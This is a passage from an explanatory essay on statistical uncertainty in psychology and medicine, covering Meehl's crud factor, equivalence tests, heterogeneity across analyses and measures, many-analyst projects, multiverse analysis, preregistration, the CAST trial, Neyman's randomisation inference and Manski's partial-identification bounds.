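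Some researchers use the term "crud factor" differently. *On the psychometric evaluation of cognitive control tasks* reports a median correlation of 0.13 between measures from different tasks and compares it with the crud factor, which it describes as the idea that correlations between 0 and 0.20 are nothing but noise. But Meehl insisted that his correlations were stable facts about the world, with real causes. They were a nuisance because they would exist whether or not the theory under test was true. A single cut-off for all of psychology cannot identify them. To show that a correlation of 0.13 is crud, researchers would need to know how strongly variables irrelevant to the theory correlate when measured in the same way in the same population.

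The crud factor is also less of a problem in randomised experiments, because random assignment breaks the link between a person's group and their background. Meehl argued in 1967 that an effect of exactly zero was still almost always false, since nearly any treatment slightly affects attention or arousal. He was confident that ten hours without food would change how well people name colours, though he expected experimental effects to be smaller. By 1990 he had limited the argument to studies of characteristics people bring with them, including experiments in which the prediction depends on such a characteristic. Lykken thought he had conceded too much. In the randomised flavanol trial, 3,562 participants were not enough to reject an effect of zero.

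### Keuth's objection

The philosopher Herbert Keuth argued in 1973 that Meehl's figure of one half had no foundation. Calculating the probability that a test will accept a hypothesis requires the prior probabilities of the hypothesis and its alternatives, which nobody knows. Keuth also pointed out that a test at the 5% level cannot accept a false directional hypothesis half the time. He objected to the urns because the chance of drawing any particular theory from an infinite number is zero or undefined.

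In their reply, Swoyer and Monson accused Keuth of confusing a theory with the statistical hypothesis that a psychologist derives from it. Women who drink more prune juice might have more boys even if the hormonal theory is false and something else is the cause. The 5% level limits how often researchers accept a difference that does not exist, but not how often a false theory predicts a real difference by chance. They added that Meehl's figure of one half was a long-run frequency over many random pairings, which does not require a probability for any particular theory.

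This answers Keuth's objection to the urns, but he was right that nobody can calculate the success rate for actual research without further assumptions. Psychologists do not choose predictions at random, and true effects may not be evenly balanced around zero. Edward Thorndike observed in 1920 that desirable traits tend to go together, so a psychologist who predicts a positive correlation between two of them will usually be right, whatever the theory. Suppose true effects in the worked example average 0.1 instead of 0. A worthless theory's success rate then approaches 69% if it always predicts a positive effect and 31% if it always predicts a negative one. The figure of one half comes from random pairing, and the rate in a real field could be well above or below it.

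### When direction is enough

The low value of a directional success also depends on the rival theory. Meehl compared a theory with a random guess. If the rival is instead a serious theory that always predicts the opposite direction, a significant result in the worked example multiplies the odds by about 23 with 50 people per group and by more than 200 with 500. More data then make a success much more informative, because a theory that predicts the wrong direction becomes very unlikely to succeed by chance.

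One reader made a similar point in the comments on Andrew Gelman's 2026 rereading of Meehl, *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and*. If the effect could really go in the opposite direction, more data are more likely to expose a false directional prediction. The reader's example was a theory that correctly predicts that a treatment becomes less effective if continued past a certain point. A doctor could act on that prediction without knowing the size of the change.

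Rescorla and Wagner's prediction that two trained signals lose strength when they are rewarded together is informative for the same reason. Someone who assumed that reward always strengthens or maintains an association would not expect any loss, so a loss of any size would count against that assumption.

Several directional predictions from the same theory can also provide stronger evidence than one. Lykken (1968), in *Statistical Significance in Psychological Research*, accepted that a false theory has about an even chance of confirmation on a single directional prediction, and recommended testing several. If five predictions are independent, a false theory has only a 1 in 32 chance of getting all the directions right. But the crud factor makes independence hard to achieve. A theory that predicts better health, higher income and more years of education for some group may get all three right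 because of social class alone.

### Predictions that exclude more

The same reasoning applies to the order of several groups. Swoyer and Monson suggested that psychologists predict the order of four group averages, which a random guess would have a 1 in 24 chance of getting right if all orders were equally likely. They also recommended predicting the shape of a curve, such as a straight line, even if the theory does not give its slope. Neither approach helps if the answer is obvious beforehand, as in their example that people aged 20 run faster than those aged 40, who run faster than those aged 60.

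Psychologists can sometimes derive numbers, too. Meehl proposed that a single dominant gene makes people vulnerable to schizophrenia, though geneticists have since found that many genes contribute. On his theory, half the siblings of a patient should carry the gene. If some psychological test gives a positive result in a proportion p₁ of carriers and p₀ of other people, the proportion of siblings who test positive should be

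p = ½p₁ + ½p₀

With values of 80% and 10%, for example, the prediction is 45%. Meehl admitted he might keep the theory even if the prediction failed, because the estimates of p₁ and p₀ could be wrong. He still thought a success would support both the theory and these estimates, since errors in them would have to cancel almost exactly to produce the right number by accident.

A range is easier to justify than a single value. Meehl imagined a theorist who could predict only that a correlation should be at least 0.35. A study tests this prediction fairly only if it is large enough to detect a correlation of that size. With 60% power, a true theory would fail the test four times in ten.

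The effect of better data depends on the range a theory predicts. The next table gives the same worthless theory's chances of success when it makes two predictions that are more specific. A study confirms that δ is above 0.2 if its whole 95% interval lies above 0.2. The prediction that δ is between 0.2 and 0.4 survives if any part of the interval falls in that range.

| People per group | Above 0.2: confirmed | Between 0.2 and 0.4: survives |
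|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | 75% |
| 500 | 6% | 35% |
| 5,000 | 12% | 20% |
| 50,000 | 14% | 15% |
| Unlimited | 16% | 14% |

Setting a minimum reduces the number of undeserved successes, but they still become more common as samples grow. Adding an upper limit and testing whether the prediction survives makes the test harder to pass with more data, as in physics. But the survival rate cannot fall below 14%, because the true difference lies in the range by chance 14% of the time.

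The minimum in such a prediction may come from a theory or from a judgement about which effects matter. Statisticians call a minimum based on such a judgement the smallest effect of interest. Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann wrote in 1954 that researchers usually want to reject a hypothesis only if it is false by enough to matter. In 1985 Serlin and Lapsley answered Meehl's papers with *Rationality in Psychological Research*, which proposed a related "good-enough principle". Researchers who follow it decide in advance how close a result must be to the predicted value.

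An equivalence test checks whether an effect is negligible, meaning closer to zero than the smallest effect of interest, Δ. Researchers test whether they can reject both effects of −Δ or lower and effects of Δ or higher. At the 5% level, this amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −Δ and Δ. More data make the test easier to pass when the true effect is negligible and harder when it is not.

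The conclusion from the flavanol trial depends on Δ, the smallest benefit worth having. The 90% interval for the effect runs from about −0.08 to 0.24 words. If Δ is 0.25 words, the trial shows that any average effect on the word count is too small to matter, but if Δ is 0.2 words, the trial is inconclusive.

Researchers therefore need to justify their choice of Δ, preferably before seeing the data. PsyTeachR's *Equivalence Testing*, a teaching guide, suggests basing Δ on practical importance, such as a reduction in pain that patients would notice, or on the smallest effects in earlier research. Another option is the effect that an original study had a 33% chance of detecting, which is about 0.3 standard deviations for a study with 50 people per group. These methods can give very different values of Δ, and a hypothesis in words does not specify which method to use.

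A further remedy is to include the crud factor in the test itself. *The Crud Factor*, an interactive calculator, compares the usual null hypothesis of zero with one that allows for background correlations. In the worked example, a researcher could require the measured difference to exceed

1.96 × √(τ² + s²)

instead of 1.96s. The worthless theory would then succeed only 2.5% of the time at any sample size. Physicists combine calibration and statistical uncertainties in the same way. More data reduce s but not τ, so with τ = 0.2 a difference below 0.39 would never count as a success, however large the study. The method also needs a value for τ from comparable variables in the same field, in the way that a physicist needs calibration data, and psychologists have only begun to estimate such values.

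## The choices between a verbal hypothesis and a reported number

The background correlations that Meehl described are one source of uncertainty that psychologists usually leave out of a confidence interval. Another source is the choices they make in turning a verbal hypothesis into a number. A second psychologist could reasonably choose differently and report a different number, even with the same participants.

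### From a sentence to an interval

Psychologists often use a noise task to test the hypothesis that violent video games make people more aggressive. After playing a video game, a participant competes against an unseen opponent to press a button first. Before each round, the participant chooses the volume and length of the noise that the loser will hear. The opponent does not exist. Psychologists take louder or longer noise as a sign of aggression.

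The noise task is one option at one stage. Researchers have others there, and at every other stage:

| Stage | Some defensible options |
|---|---|
| Concept | Acts meant to hurt someone; hostile feelings; aggressive thoughts |
| Measure | Noise for an opponent; hot sauce for someone who dislikes it; teachers' reports of fights |
| Task | Which violent game, and which game to compare it with; how long people play; whether the opponent provokes them |
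| Sample | Students, children or regular players; one country or several |
| Exclusions | People who doubt that the opponent exists; people who know the game already; nobody |
| Statistical model | Average volume, or volume multiplied by length; with or without adjustment for sex and earlier aggression |
| Conclusion | A claim about this noise task, about short-term aggression, or about violence in daily life |

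With only three options at each of the first six stages, there would be 3⁶, or 729, paths from the hypothesis to a number. Each path has its own true effect, the difference an experiment on that path would find with unlimited participants. At best, a published 95% interval has its stated coverage only for the effect on the path the researcher took. It does not show how far the effects on the other 728 paths are from that one.

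Researchers can revisit some of these choices without running a new experiment. Analytic flexibility is the range of defensible ways to process and analyse the same data. In the noise task, researchers can score volume, length or both, and can average every round or use only the first, which comes before any provocation. The psychologist Malte Elson has counted more than 150 ways to score the task in about 130 publications. Choices of measure, task and sample are harder to revisit because the data for the alternatives usually do not exist.

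### Construct validity

Even a perfectly precise noise score might be a poor measure of aggression. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the standard account of construct validity, the extent to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. No instrument gives a person's true level of aggression, so psychologists instead check whether the noise score varies as their theory predicts. For example, it should be higher after an insult and among people with a record of violence, and it should be largely unrelated to how well people hear.

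These checks are indirect. Suppose two measures of aggression each correlate at 0.6 with aggression itself and have nothing else in common. They will then correlate with each other at 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. But a psychologist who observes a correlation of 0.36 cannot infer that each measure correlates at 0.6 with aggression, because both might partly reflect competitiveness.

If a violent game also makes people more competitive, the change in the noise score is

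a × (change in aggression) + c × (change in competitiveness)

where a and c describe how strongly the score responds to each. The standard error describes the chance variation in this sum and gives no information about c. A physicist would limit c with calibration data. A psychologist would need a measure of aggression already known to be free of competitiveness, and checking that measure raises the same problem. A loosely stated theory makes the problem worse, since it implies few definite results to check a measure against.

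### Widening the interval

Suppose the noise study finds an effect of 0.20 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.05. The published 95% interval is 0.20 ± 1.96 × 0.05, or 0.10 to 0.30.

Now suppose that true effects vary with a standard deviation of 0.08 between defensible analyses and 0.10 between defensible measures. Variation of this kind, beyond what sampling error explains, is heterogeneity. If the sources are independent, their squares add, as in a physicist's error budget:

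√(0.05² + 0.08² + 0.10²) = 0.137

The interval for the average effect over all the admissible measures and analyses is 0.20 ± 1.96 × 0.137, or about −0.07 to 0.47. Four times as many participants would narrow the published interval to between 0.15 and 0.25, but the wider one would still run from −0.06 to 0.46. Using more measures would narrow the wider interval more. If the psychologist averaged the results of four measures and four analyses, and the sampling error stayed at 0.05, it would run from 0.04 to 0.36.

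In *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) propose this calculation, with a further term for differences between populations. They see no reason to care more about one design and analysis than about all the equally justifiable ones. They also reviewed projects in which only one source of heterogeneity varied, and expressed its size as H, the factor by which a researcher must multiply the standard error to allow for it. The median H was 1.08 when laboratories repeated the same experiment on different groups of people, and 4.08 when only the analysis varied, although the second figure is based on only five estimates.

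In two projects that varied the experimental design, the median H was 3.36 across 11 estimates. In one of them, researchers randomly assigned participants to 45 designs that tested whether competition affects moral behaviour. The spread between designs ranged from 0.14 to 0.78 standard deviations, with a median of 0.23, so the 0.10 in the worked example is modest.

Holzmeister and colleagues suggest that doubling the standard error would be a conservative correction, but they think it is too early to recommend a fixed multiplier. No fixed multiplier could suit every study, because H depends on sample size. In the worked example, H is 2.7 with the original sample and 5.2 with four times as many participants, although the results vary across measures and analyses by the same amount in both cases.

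A wider interval also means that a significant result is weaker evidence for a hypothesis. Holzmeister and colleagues imagine a field in which 30% of hypotheses are true and studies have 90% power. Without heterogeneity, 88.5% of significant results support true hypotheses, but only 49.2% do if H is 2.

The main difficulty is getting numbers like 0.08 and 0.10. To estimate the spread between measures, a psychologist has to decide which measures are admissible and then try a fair selection of them. The hypothesis "Violent games make people more aggressive" does not specify whether hot sauce, hostile thoughts or fights at school are admissible. If the spread between measures is 0.23 instead of 0.10, the interval becomes −0.29 to 0.69. Two psychologists who admit different measures could therefore publish very different intervals from the same experiment, and neither could use the hypothesis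 to show that the other's choice was wrong.

Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, argues that anything an analyst leaves out of a model does not widen the error bar. Physicists face this problem too, as the loose fibre in the OPERA experiment showed. But the OPERA team and its critics agreed that they were measuring the speed of the neutrinos, whereas psychologists who disagree about a list of measures may also disagree about what quantity they are trying to measure.

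### Many teams, one data set

The spread between analyses is easier to study than the spread between measures, because many people can analyse the same data. For *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to those with light skin. Most of the answers were odds ratios above 1, which mean higher odds for players with dark skin. The median was 1.31, or 31% higher odds.

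In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 teams the same brain scans of 108 people who had made decisions about gambles. Each team had to say yes or no to each of nine hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions. No two teams analysed the scans in the same way.

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022), Breznau, Rinke and colleagues gave 73 teams survey data from 31 countries. The teams tested the hypothesis that immigration reduces public support for social policies, such as state pensions and health care. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, for a total of 89 conclusions.

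*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026) reports a much larger project, in which 457 analysts reanalysed 100 published claims. They carried out 504 reanalyses, with at least five for each claim.

| Project | Analysts | Spread of results | Conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Many Analysts, One Data Set* | 29 teams | Odds ratios from 0.89 to 2.93 | 69% found a significant effect; 31% did not |
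| *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* | 70 teams | From no active points in the brain to tens of thousands | 84% said yes to one hypothesis, 6% to each of three, and 21% to 37% to the other five |
| Breznau and colleagues | 73 teams | Of 1,253 estimates, about 25% significantly negative and 17% significantly positive | 61% rejected the hypothesis; 26% supported it; 13% called it untestable |
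| Aczel and colleagues | 457 people | 34% of estimates within 0.05 standard deviations of the original, and 57% within 0.20 | 74% agreed with the original; 24% found no effect or were unsure; 2% found the opposite |

Lack of skill does not appear to explain much of this disagreement. Aczel and colleagues found that analysts who rated their own expertise highly agreed no more than the others did. Breznau and colleagues found no significant association between a team's results and its expertise or prior beliefs. The 107 decisions about data and models that they recorded across the teams together explained less than 3% of the variation in the estimates. Researchers also interpreted numbers differently, since the share of a team's own tests that supported its conclusion explained only about a third of the variation in conclusions.

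Some of the disagreement did come from error. Four of the brain-imaging teams used models that did not separate the response to possible gains from general brain activity. *One data set, many analysts* (Kummerfeld and Jones, 2023) attributes part of the variation in such projects to avoidable pitfalls.

Conclusions can also differ more than the results they are based on. Many of the brain-imaging teams produced closely correlated maps of activity but reached different conclusions after deciding which activity counted as significant. When Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues pooled the maps, they found significant activity for eight of the nine hypotheses.

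Aczel and colleagues' project left out studies whose results nobody could reproduce with the original method, and claims too ambiguous to match with a single statistical test, so its samples were not a worst case. The analysts could also read the original paper, which may have drawn them towards its method. Even so, all the analysts of a claim agreed with the original conclusion for only 34 of the 100 claims. The proportion was nearly half for experiments and less than a third for observational studies. This fits Spescha's view that control over data collection matters, although the comparison was exploratory.

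### When the teams answer different questions

Critics object that the teams in these projects were not all answering the same question. Rohrer, Davey Smith and Munafò (2025), in *What can be learned when multiple analysts arrive at different estimates*, recall this criticism of the red-card project. Some teams compared how often players with dark and light skin received red cards. Others tried to isolate racial bias by adjusting for other differences between the players, such as position. Both readings of the question are reasonable, but they lead to different quantities.

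Two of the project's critics chose the question about racial bias and reanalysed the data with 486 statistical models. The median odds ratio was 1.28, close to the original teams' median, but the standard deviation of the estimates was only 0.06, compared with 0.45 among the teams. Two extreme results had inflated the teams' figure. The critics chose the models themselves, so the narrow spread partly reflects their judgement. But they also found ten original teams that had clearly asked about racial bias, and the standard deviation among those was 0.10.

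Having a definite question helped the critics rule out some analyses. They refused to adjust for goals scored, for example, because a player who has been sent off cannot score. They could see this from a clear account of what causes what, without an equation for racial bias.

The 486 estimates were close together, but only 68% were statistically significant, almost the same as the share of teams that had found a significant effect. When an estimate is near the significance threshold, a small difference can change whether it is significant. Counting significant results therefore exaggerates how much analysts disagree about the size of an effect.

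The agreement did not show that the estimate was right, either. The data did not include how many minutes each player spent on the pitch. The critics calculated that if a missing factor like this were even modestly related to both skin tone and red cards, the effect could become insignificant. All 486 models had this weakness, and the critics thought the data probably did not show real bias.

In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, Engzell (2023) makes a similar objection to the immigration project. The teams had several measures of immigration and six questions about policies as different as pensions and housing. He argues that they tested several hypotheses, so it would have been remarkable if their results had not varied. Most of their estimates were also close to zero, in line with the published study that had prompted the project.

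In *Reply to Engzell*, Breznau and Rinke (2023) answer that wide variation remained after they accounted for the measures each team had used. About 11% of the total variation was between teams, and the rest was between models from the same team. They agree that sharper hypotheses might reduce the variation, but say nobody has the evidence to know whether they would reduce it much.

Aczel and colleagues consider vague hypotheses a plausible cause of disagreement, but had no controlled way to test this. The brain-imaging project gives one reason to doubt it. Its hypotheses already named a brain region and a feature of the task. When Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues applied the same significance threshold and the same definition of each region to every team's map, the answers still varied about as much as before, so much of the variation must have arisen earlier, while the teams were processing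 the scans.

If the critics are right about the red-card and immigration projects, the problem lies less in unreliable data analysis than in questions that did not identify a quantity. This supports the view that informal hypotheses add uncertainty. It also suggests that researchers can address the problem without a mathematical theory by defining the estimand, the exact quantity an analysis is meant to estimate. Kowall and colleagues (2025), in *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, came to a similar view after analysts disagreed about whether marriage affects heart disease. For example, the effect of getting married is a different quantity from the effect of years of married life.

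Kowall and colleagues list five things that an estimand must specify. For the noise study, they could be:

- **Population:** adults aged 18 to 25 in one country.
- **Treatment:** 20 minutes of one named violent game, compared with one named non-violent game.
- **Outcome:** the average volume chosen over 25 rounds.
- **Later events:** if people stop early, the rounds they completed still count.
- **Summary:** the difference between the two group averages.

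### Yarkoni's argument

A psychologist who defines a quantity this exactly can give an interval for it, but the published conclusion is likely to be about violent games and aggression in general. The psychologist Tal Yarkoni criticised this move from a specific quantity to a general claim in *The Generalizability Crisis*, published in 2022 with replies.

His argument is about what a statistical model treats as a sample. Psychologists usually treat participants as a random sample from a larger population, so the standard error accounts for the chance that other people would respond differently. They often treat the games, pictures or word lists in an experiment as fixed, so the standard error does not account for how results might differ with other materials, even though the conclusion covers them. Herbert Clark made the same criticism in 1973 of psychologists who drew conclusions about language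 from small sets of words.

Suppose the noise study uses one pair of games, and the true effect varies between such pairs with a standard deviation of 0.15. With k pairs, the standard error for games in general is

√(0.05² + 0.15²/k)

For an effect of 0.20 with a sampling error of 0.05, the interval runs from −0.11 to 0.51 with one pair and from 0.08 to 0.32 with 20 pairs. A researcher who uses only one pair cannot estimate the standard deviation between pairs, 0.15, and so cannot tell from the data that the published interval of 0.10 to 0.30 is too narrow for the claim.

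One of Yarkoni's examples was the finding that witnesses who describe a robber's face become worse at recognising it. Dozens of laboratories had repeated the experiment, all with the same short video. Together they measured the effect for that video precisely, but could not tell how much it would differ for another robber. Yarkoni recommended that psychologists vary more features of their experiments and include this variation in their models, or limit their conclusions to what they tested.

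Daniël Lakens, Duygu Uygun-Tunç and Mehmet Necip Tunç denied that there was a crisis. They argued that a scientist can propose a general claim as a conjecture, test it in new conditions and restrict it where it fails, without first estimating how much the effect varies. They also objected that nobody can define the full set of ways to measure a concept like aggression, so no model could include them all.

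Their second objection is correct, and it is also why nobody can calculate the wider interval. But it is weaker as a defence of current practice, because if nobody can define the full set, psychologists cannot put an error bar on the general claim and should not present the narrow interval as one. The first objection works only if researchers restrict their claims after failures, and Meehl complained that they often explained the failures away.

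Douglas Mook argued in 1983 that a laboratory result does not have to generalise if its purpose is to test a theory's prediction. For example, Harry Harlow found that infant monkeys clung to a cloth model of a mother even when a wire model supplied the milk. Regardless of the size of the effect in other conditions, this counted against the theory that infants become attached to whatever feeds them. Mook's argument does not help a psychologist who wants to tell parents how much violent games affect their children.

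### Multiverse analysis

Sara Steegen and colleagues introduced multiverse analysis to psychology in 2016. A researcher lists the defensible options at each step of an analysis, runs every combination and reports how the results vary. The 486 red-card models came from a list of this kind. Age, height and weight could each be left out of the model, included as a straight line or included as a curve. Position had three versions, as did club or country, and the player's share of victories was either included or left out. This gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 486 combinations.

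The method can also cover alternative ways to combine survey questions. *RobustiPy* (2026) describes software that averages the answers to every possible combination of questions. Seven questions about feeling morally impure give 127 combinations, and four questions about intentions to network professionally give 15. The questions came from a study that a journal retracted after the blog Data Colada alleged that someone had altered the data. The results still appeared to support the study's hypothesis in the published data, because every combination used the same altered answers.

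A multiverse analysis measures how much results vary across a list of analysis options. It does not account for unlisted options, uncollected measures or biases shared by all the analyses. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* (2025) points out that the approach assumes every listed method is correct. If some are wrong, the range of results reflects mistakes as well as genuine uncertainty.

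Breznau and colleagues found a sign that lists of researchers' decisions are incomplete. They simulated 2,304 models of the immigration data, and 23 decisions explained about 16% of the variation between them. The 107 decisions they recorded among real teams explained far less. They think researchers make many small choices without noticing them, which would leave those choices off any list.

*The multiplicity of analysis strategies jeopardizes replicability* (2021) likens multiverse analysis to the practice in climatology and hydrology of running several models and reporting how far they disagree. Scientists who use mathematical models evidently still have to choose between defensible ones.

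### Preregistration

A researcher who preregisters a study files the hypothesis, measures and planned analysis in a dated record, usually before collecting the data. This prevents the researcher from choosing an analysis because of its result. Suppose someone tries ten analyses of the noise data, whose results vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.08, and reports the largest effect. On average, the reported effect will be about 0.12 too high. Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken warned in 2013 that researchers who run only one analysis can still introduce this kind of bias if different data would have led them to choose another.

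Preregistration removes the bias of 0.12 but leaves the spread of 0.08, because a different researcher could have registered another analysis for equally good reasons. The teams in the immigration project submitted their plans before running their models and still disagreed. Aczel and colleagues therefore expect preregistration to have little effect on the variation between analyses. They do expect it to reduce or remove the difference in their data between the original studies, which reported a median effect of 0.43 standard deviations, and the reanalyses, which reported a median of 0.35.

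Researchers can combine preregistration with a multiverse analysis. *ManyBabies 3* (2026), which reports an experiment in many laboratories on whether infants learn abstract rules, describes how the investigators had to specify their exclusions and analyses in advance to preregister the study. They could justify many of these choices from earlier research, but they ran a multiverse analysis because they had no idea what difference the others would make. Holzmeister and colleagues recommend registering the multiverse too, so that researchers cannot pick its options after seeing the results. The analysis would still not show the spread between measures unless the investigators had also collected data with several measures.

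## How medicine uses randomisation in place of theory

Like psychologists, medical researchers often start from hypotheses in words and have to make many of the same choices about what to measure and how to analyse it. In a randomised trial, however, they assign treatments at random. They know exactly how the assignment works, so they can calculate an interval for the treatment's average effect without any theory of how the treatment produces it.

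### The CAST trial

Some people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. These people are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing them prevents sudden death.

Veeva's trial database entry, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, reports that 27 clinical centres began enrolling patients in June 1987, with a target of 4,400. Doctors first tried the drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine to find one that worked for each patient. According to the investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 patients had entered this phase by March 1989, and one of the drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them. Only those patients entered the randomised phase, in which they received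 either the drug or a placebo without knowing which. This was a favourable test of the hypothesis, because the drug had already had the effect doctors wanted on each patient's heartbeat.

The investigators stopped giving encainide and flecainide in April 1989 because too many patients taking them were dying. The final report, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), shows that after an average of 10 months, 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. Disturbed heart rhythm killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Non-fatal problems such as fainting were equally common in both groups. The moricizine part of the trial also ended early, in August 1991, because of excess deaths.

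The investigators did not know why the drugs killed people. The trial could not show whether the extra heartbeats themselves are dangerous, because suppressing them might have saved some patients while the drugs killed more in another way. Doctors did not need to know this to stop prescribing the drugs to similar patients.

### An interval from the assignment alone

The statistician Jerzy Neyman showed in 1923 how to calculate such an interval. He supposed that each patient has two potential outcomes, one with the treatment and one without it. The treatment's effect on a patient is the difference between these outcomes, but researchers can observe only one of them.

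Suppose four patients would take these numbers of days to recover:

| Patient | With treatment | Without treatment | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 7 | 11 | −4 |
| D | 8 | 10 | −2 |
| Average | 6 | 8 | −2 |

A researcher picks two of four patients at random to treat and compares the two group averages. Of the six possible choices, treating A and B gives a difference of −6 days, treating C and D gives +2, and each of the other four gives −2. Any one trial can therefore give the wrong answer, but the six results average −2 days, the true average effect.

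The same is true of any number of patients. If the researcher treats n₁ patients out of n, each patient has a probability of n₁/n of receiving the treatment. If Yᵢ(1) is patient i's outcome with treatment, the expected average in the treated group is

(1/n₁) × Σ Yᵢ(1) × (n₁/n) = (1/n) × Σ Yᵢ(1)

This is the average outcome if everyone received the treatment. The same argument applies to the n₀ untreated patients, so the expected difference between the groups equals the average effect. *Bridging Finite and Super Population Causal Inference* (2017) gives Neyman's formula for how much the difference varies between possible assignments:

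variance = S₁²/n₁ + S₀²/n₀ − Sτ²/n

S₁² and S₀² are the variances of the patients' outcomes with and without treatment, and Sτ² is the variance of their individual effects. For the four patients, the formula gives 3.33/2 + 8.67/2 − 2.67/4 = 5.33, which equals the variance of the six results.

Researchers can estimate the first two terms from the two groups, but not the third, because they never see both outcomes for the same patient. Neyman left out the third term, which can only widen the interval because the term is never negative. *A paradox from randomization-based causal inference* (2014) notes that the extra width disappears only if the treatment has the same effect on everyone. In a large trial, the difference between the groups approximately follows a normal distribution, so an interval extending 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed difference has coverage of at least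 about 95%.

In CAST, 8.3% of patients on the drugs died, compared with 3.5% of those on placebo. The difference is 4.8 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2, so the 95% confidence interval is 2.5 to 7.2 extra deaths per 100 patients.

*A Potential Tale of Two by Two Tables from Completely Randomized Experiments* (2015) compares Neyman's approach with Ronald Fisher's, which tests the hypothesis that a treatment makes no difference to anybody. If that were true of the CAST drugs, the same 89 patients would have died whichever treatment they were assigned, and fewer than one in 5,000 random assignments would split them as unevenly as 63 to 26. Neither calculation allows for the investigators' decision to stop the trial because of the deaths. Stopping a trial for this reason tends to exaggerate the estimated effect.

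A physicist has to model an apparatus to work out how probable each reading is. In a trial, the investigators set the probabilities themselves by assigning treatments at random, which is why *Neymanian inference in randomized experiments* (2024) calls randomisation a transparent basis for quantifying uncertainty. They still have to assume that one patient's treatment doesn't affect another patient's outcome, as it might with a vaccine, and they must record an outcome for everyone.

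### What the interval omits

Neyman's interval estimates the average effect of assigning a treatment to the patients in the trial, measured on one recorded outcome. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) stresses that this average is over the people in the experiment, not a larger population. The same calculation would work for that population if the patients were a random sample of it, but they are usually volunteers at hospitals that agreed to take part. The CAST investigators said they did not know whether their results applied to other people who might take the drugs.

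The interval also applies to only one outcome. If the CAST investigators had counted extra heartbeats instead of deaths, they would have reported a success. A milder version of this problem arose in a recent trial of the drug pelacarsen, which lowers lipoprotein(a), a cholesterol-carrying particle in the blood. Genetic studies suggest that this particle causes heart disease, and the drug lowered it by 78% in a trial of 8,322 patients. But *Lp(a) HORIZON Shows Pelacarsen Lowers Lp(a) 78% But Not Cardiovascular Events* (Campbell, 2026) reports a hazard ratio of 1.02, meaning that heart attacks, strokes and similar events occurred at almost the same rate on the drug as on placebo. This result could not have been predicted from the interval for lipoprotein(a), even a very precise one.

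When some people don't follow their assigned treatment, comparing the groups as assigned measures the effect of being assigned to the treatment rather than the effect of taking it. Suppose a drug lowers the risk of a heart attack by 10 percentage points in people who take it, but 30% of those assigned to it never do. Assignment to the drug then lowers the risk by 7 points on average. Comparing people who took the drug with everyone else would undo the randomisation, because people who take their pills may differ in other ways from people who don't.

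Researchers can instead divide 7 by 0.7 to recover the 10 points, if assignment affects people only through the drug. But this gives the effect only for people who take the drug when assigned to it. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026), the economist Charles Manski argues that researchers who use this approach replace the question that matters for policy with one they can answer with a single number.

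### Bounds without assumptions

Manski's alternative is to report everything the data allow. Suppose 1,000 patients receive a treatment and the investigators lose contact with 200 of them. Of the other 800, 480 recover, or 60%. The usual 95% interval is

60% ± 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 800) = 60% ± 3.4 points

This interval is appropriate only if the lost patients recovered as often as the rest, apart from chance differences. But some may have left because they felt worse, and others because they had recovered and saw no reason to come back.

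Manski first asks what follows with no assumption about the missing patients. If none of them recovered, the rate among all 1,000 is 480/1,000, or 48%. If all of them did, it is 680/1,000, or 68%. In general,

p × (1 − m) ≤ recovery rate ≤ p × (1 − m) + m

where p is the rate among patients with known outcomes and m is the proportion missing. The width of the range is m, here 20 percentage points. With ten times as many patients and the same proportion lost, the usual interval would narrow to ±1.1 points, but Manski's bounds would still be 20 points apart.

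For these 1,000 patients, the bounds are certain. If the patients are a random sample of a larger population, researchers must also allow for sampling error at each end when they apply the bounds to that population. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) describes a method for this that Manski developed with the economist Guido Imbens. Here, the method gives a range of about 45% to 70%.

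A researcher who wants a narrower range has to assume something about the 200 lost patients:

| Assumption about the lost patients | Recovery rate among all 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 48% to 68% |
| They recovered no more often than the others | 48% to 60% |
| Between 40% and 70% of them recovered | 56% to 62% |
| They recovered exactly as often as the others | 60% |

This precision requires stronger assumptions, which make the conclusion less credible. Manski calls this the Law of Decreasing Credibility. Readers can use it to see how much of a narrow result comes from data and how much from assumptions, but it does not determine which assumption to choose.

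Assumptions can also connect different sets of data. In one of Manski's examples, the survival rate is between 40% and 70% for one doctor's patients, between 20% and 60% for a second's and between 50% and 100% for a third's. If a researcher can credibly assume that all three groups have the same survival rate, it must be between 50% and 60%, where the three ranges overlap.

Critics find the bounds too wide to be useful. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran used the idea in 1953 for surveys with missing answers but abandoned it for this reason, and bounds on treatment effects often include zero. Suppose the patients above were the treated arm of a trial. The investigators also lost track of 200 of the 1,000 patients in the placebo arm, and 400 of the other 800 recovered. The observed benefit is 10 percentage points, with a conventional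 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 15. Without any assumption about the lost patients, the effect could be anything from −12 to +28 points.

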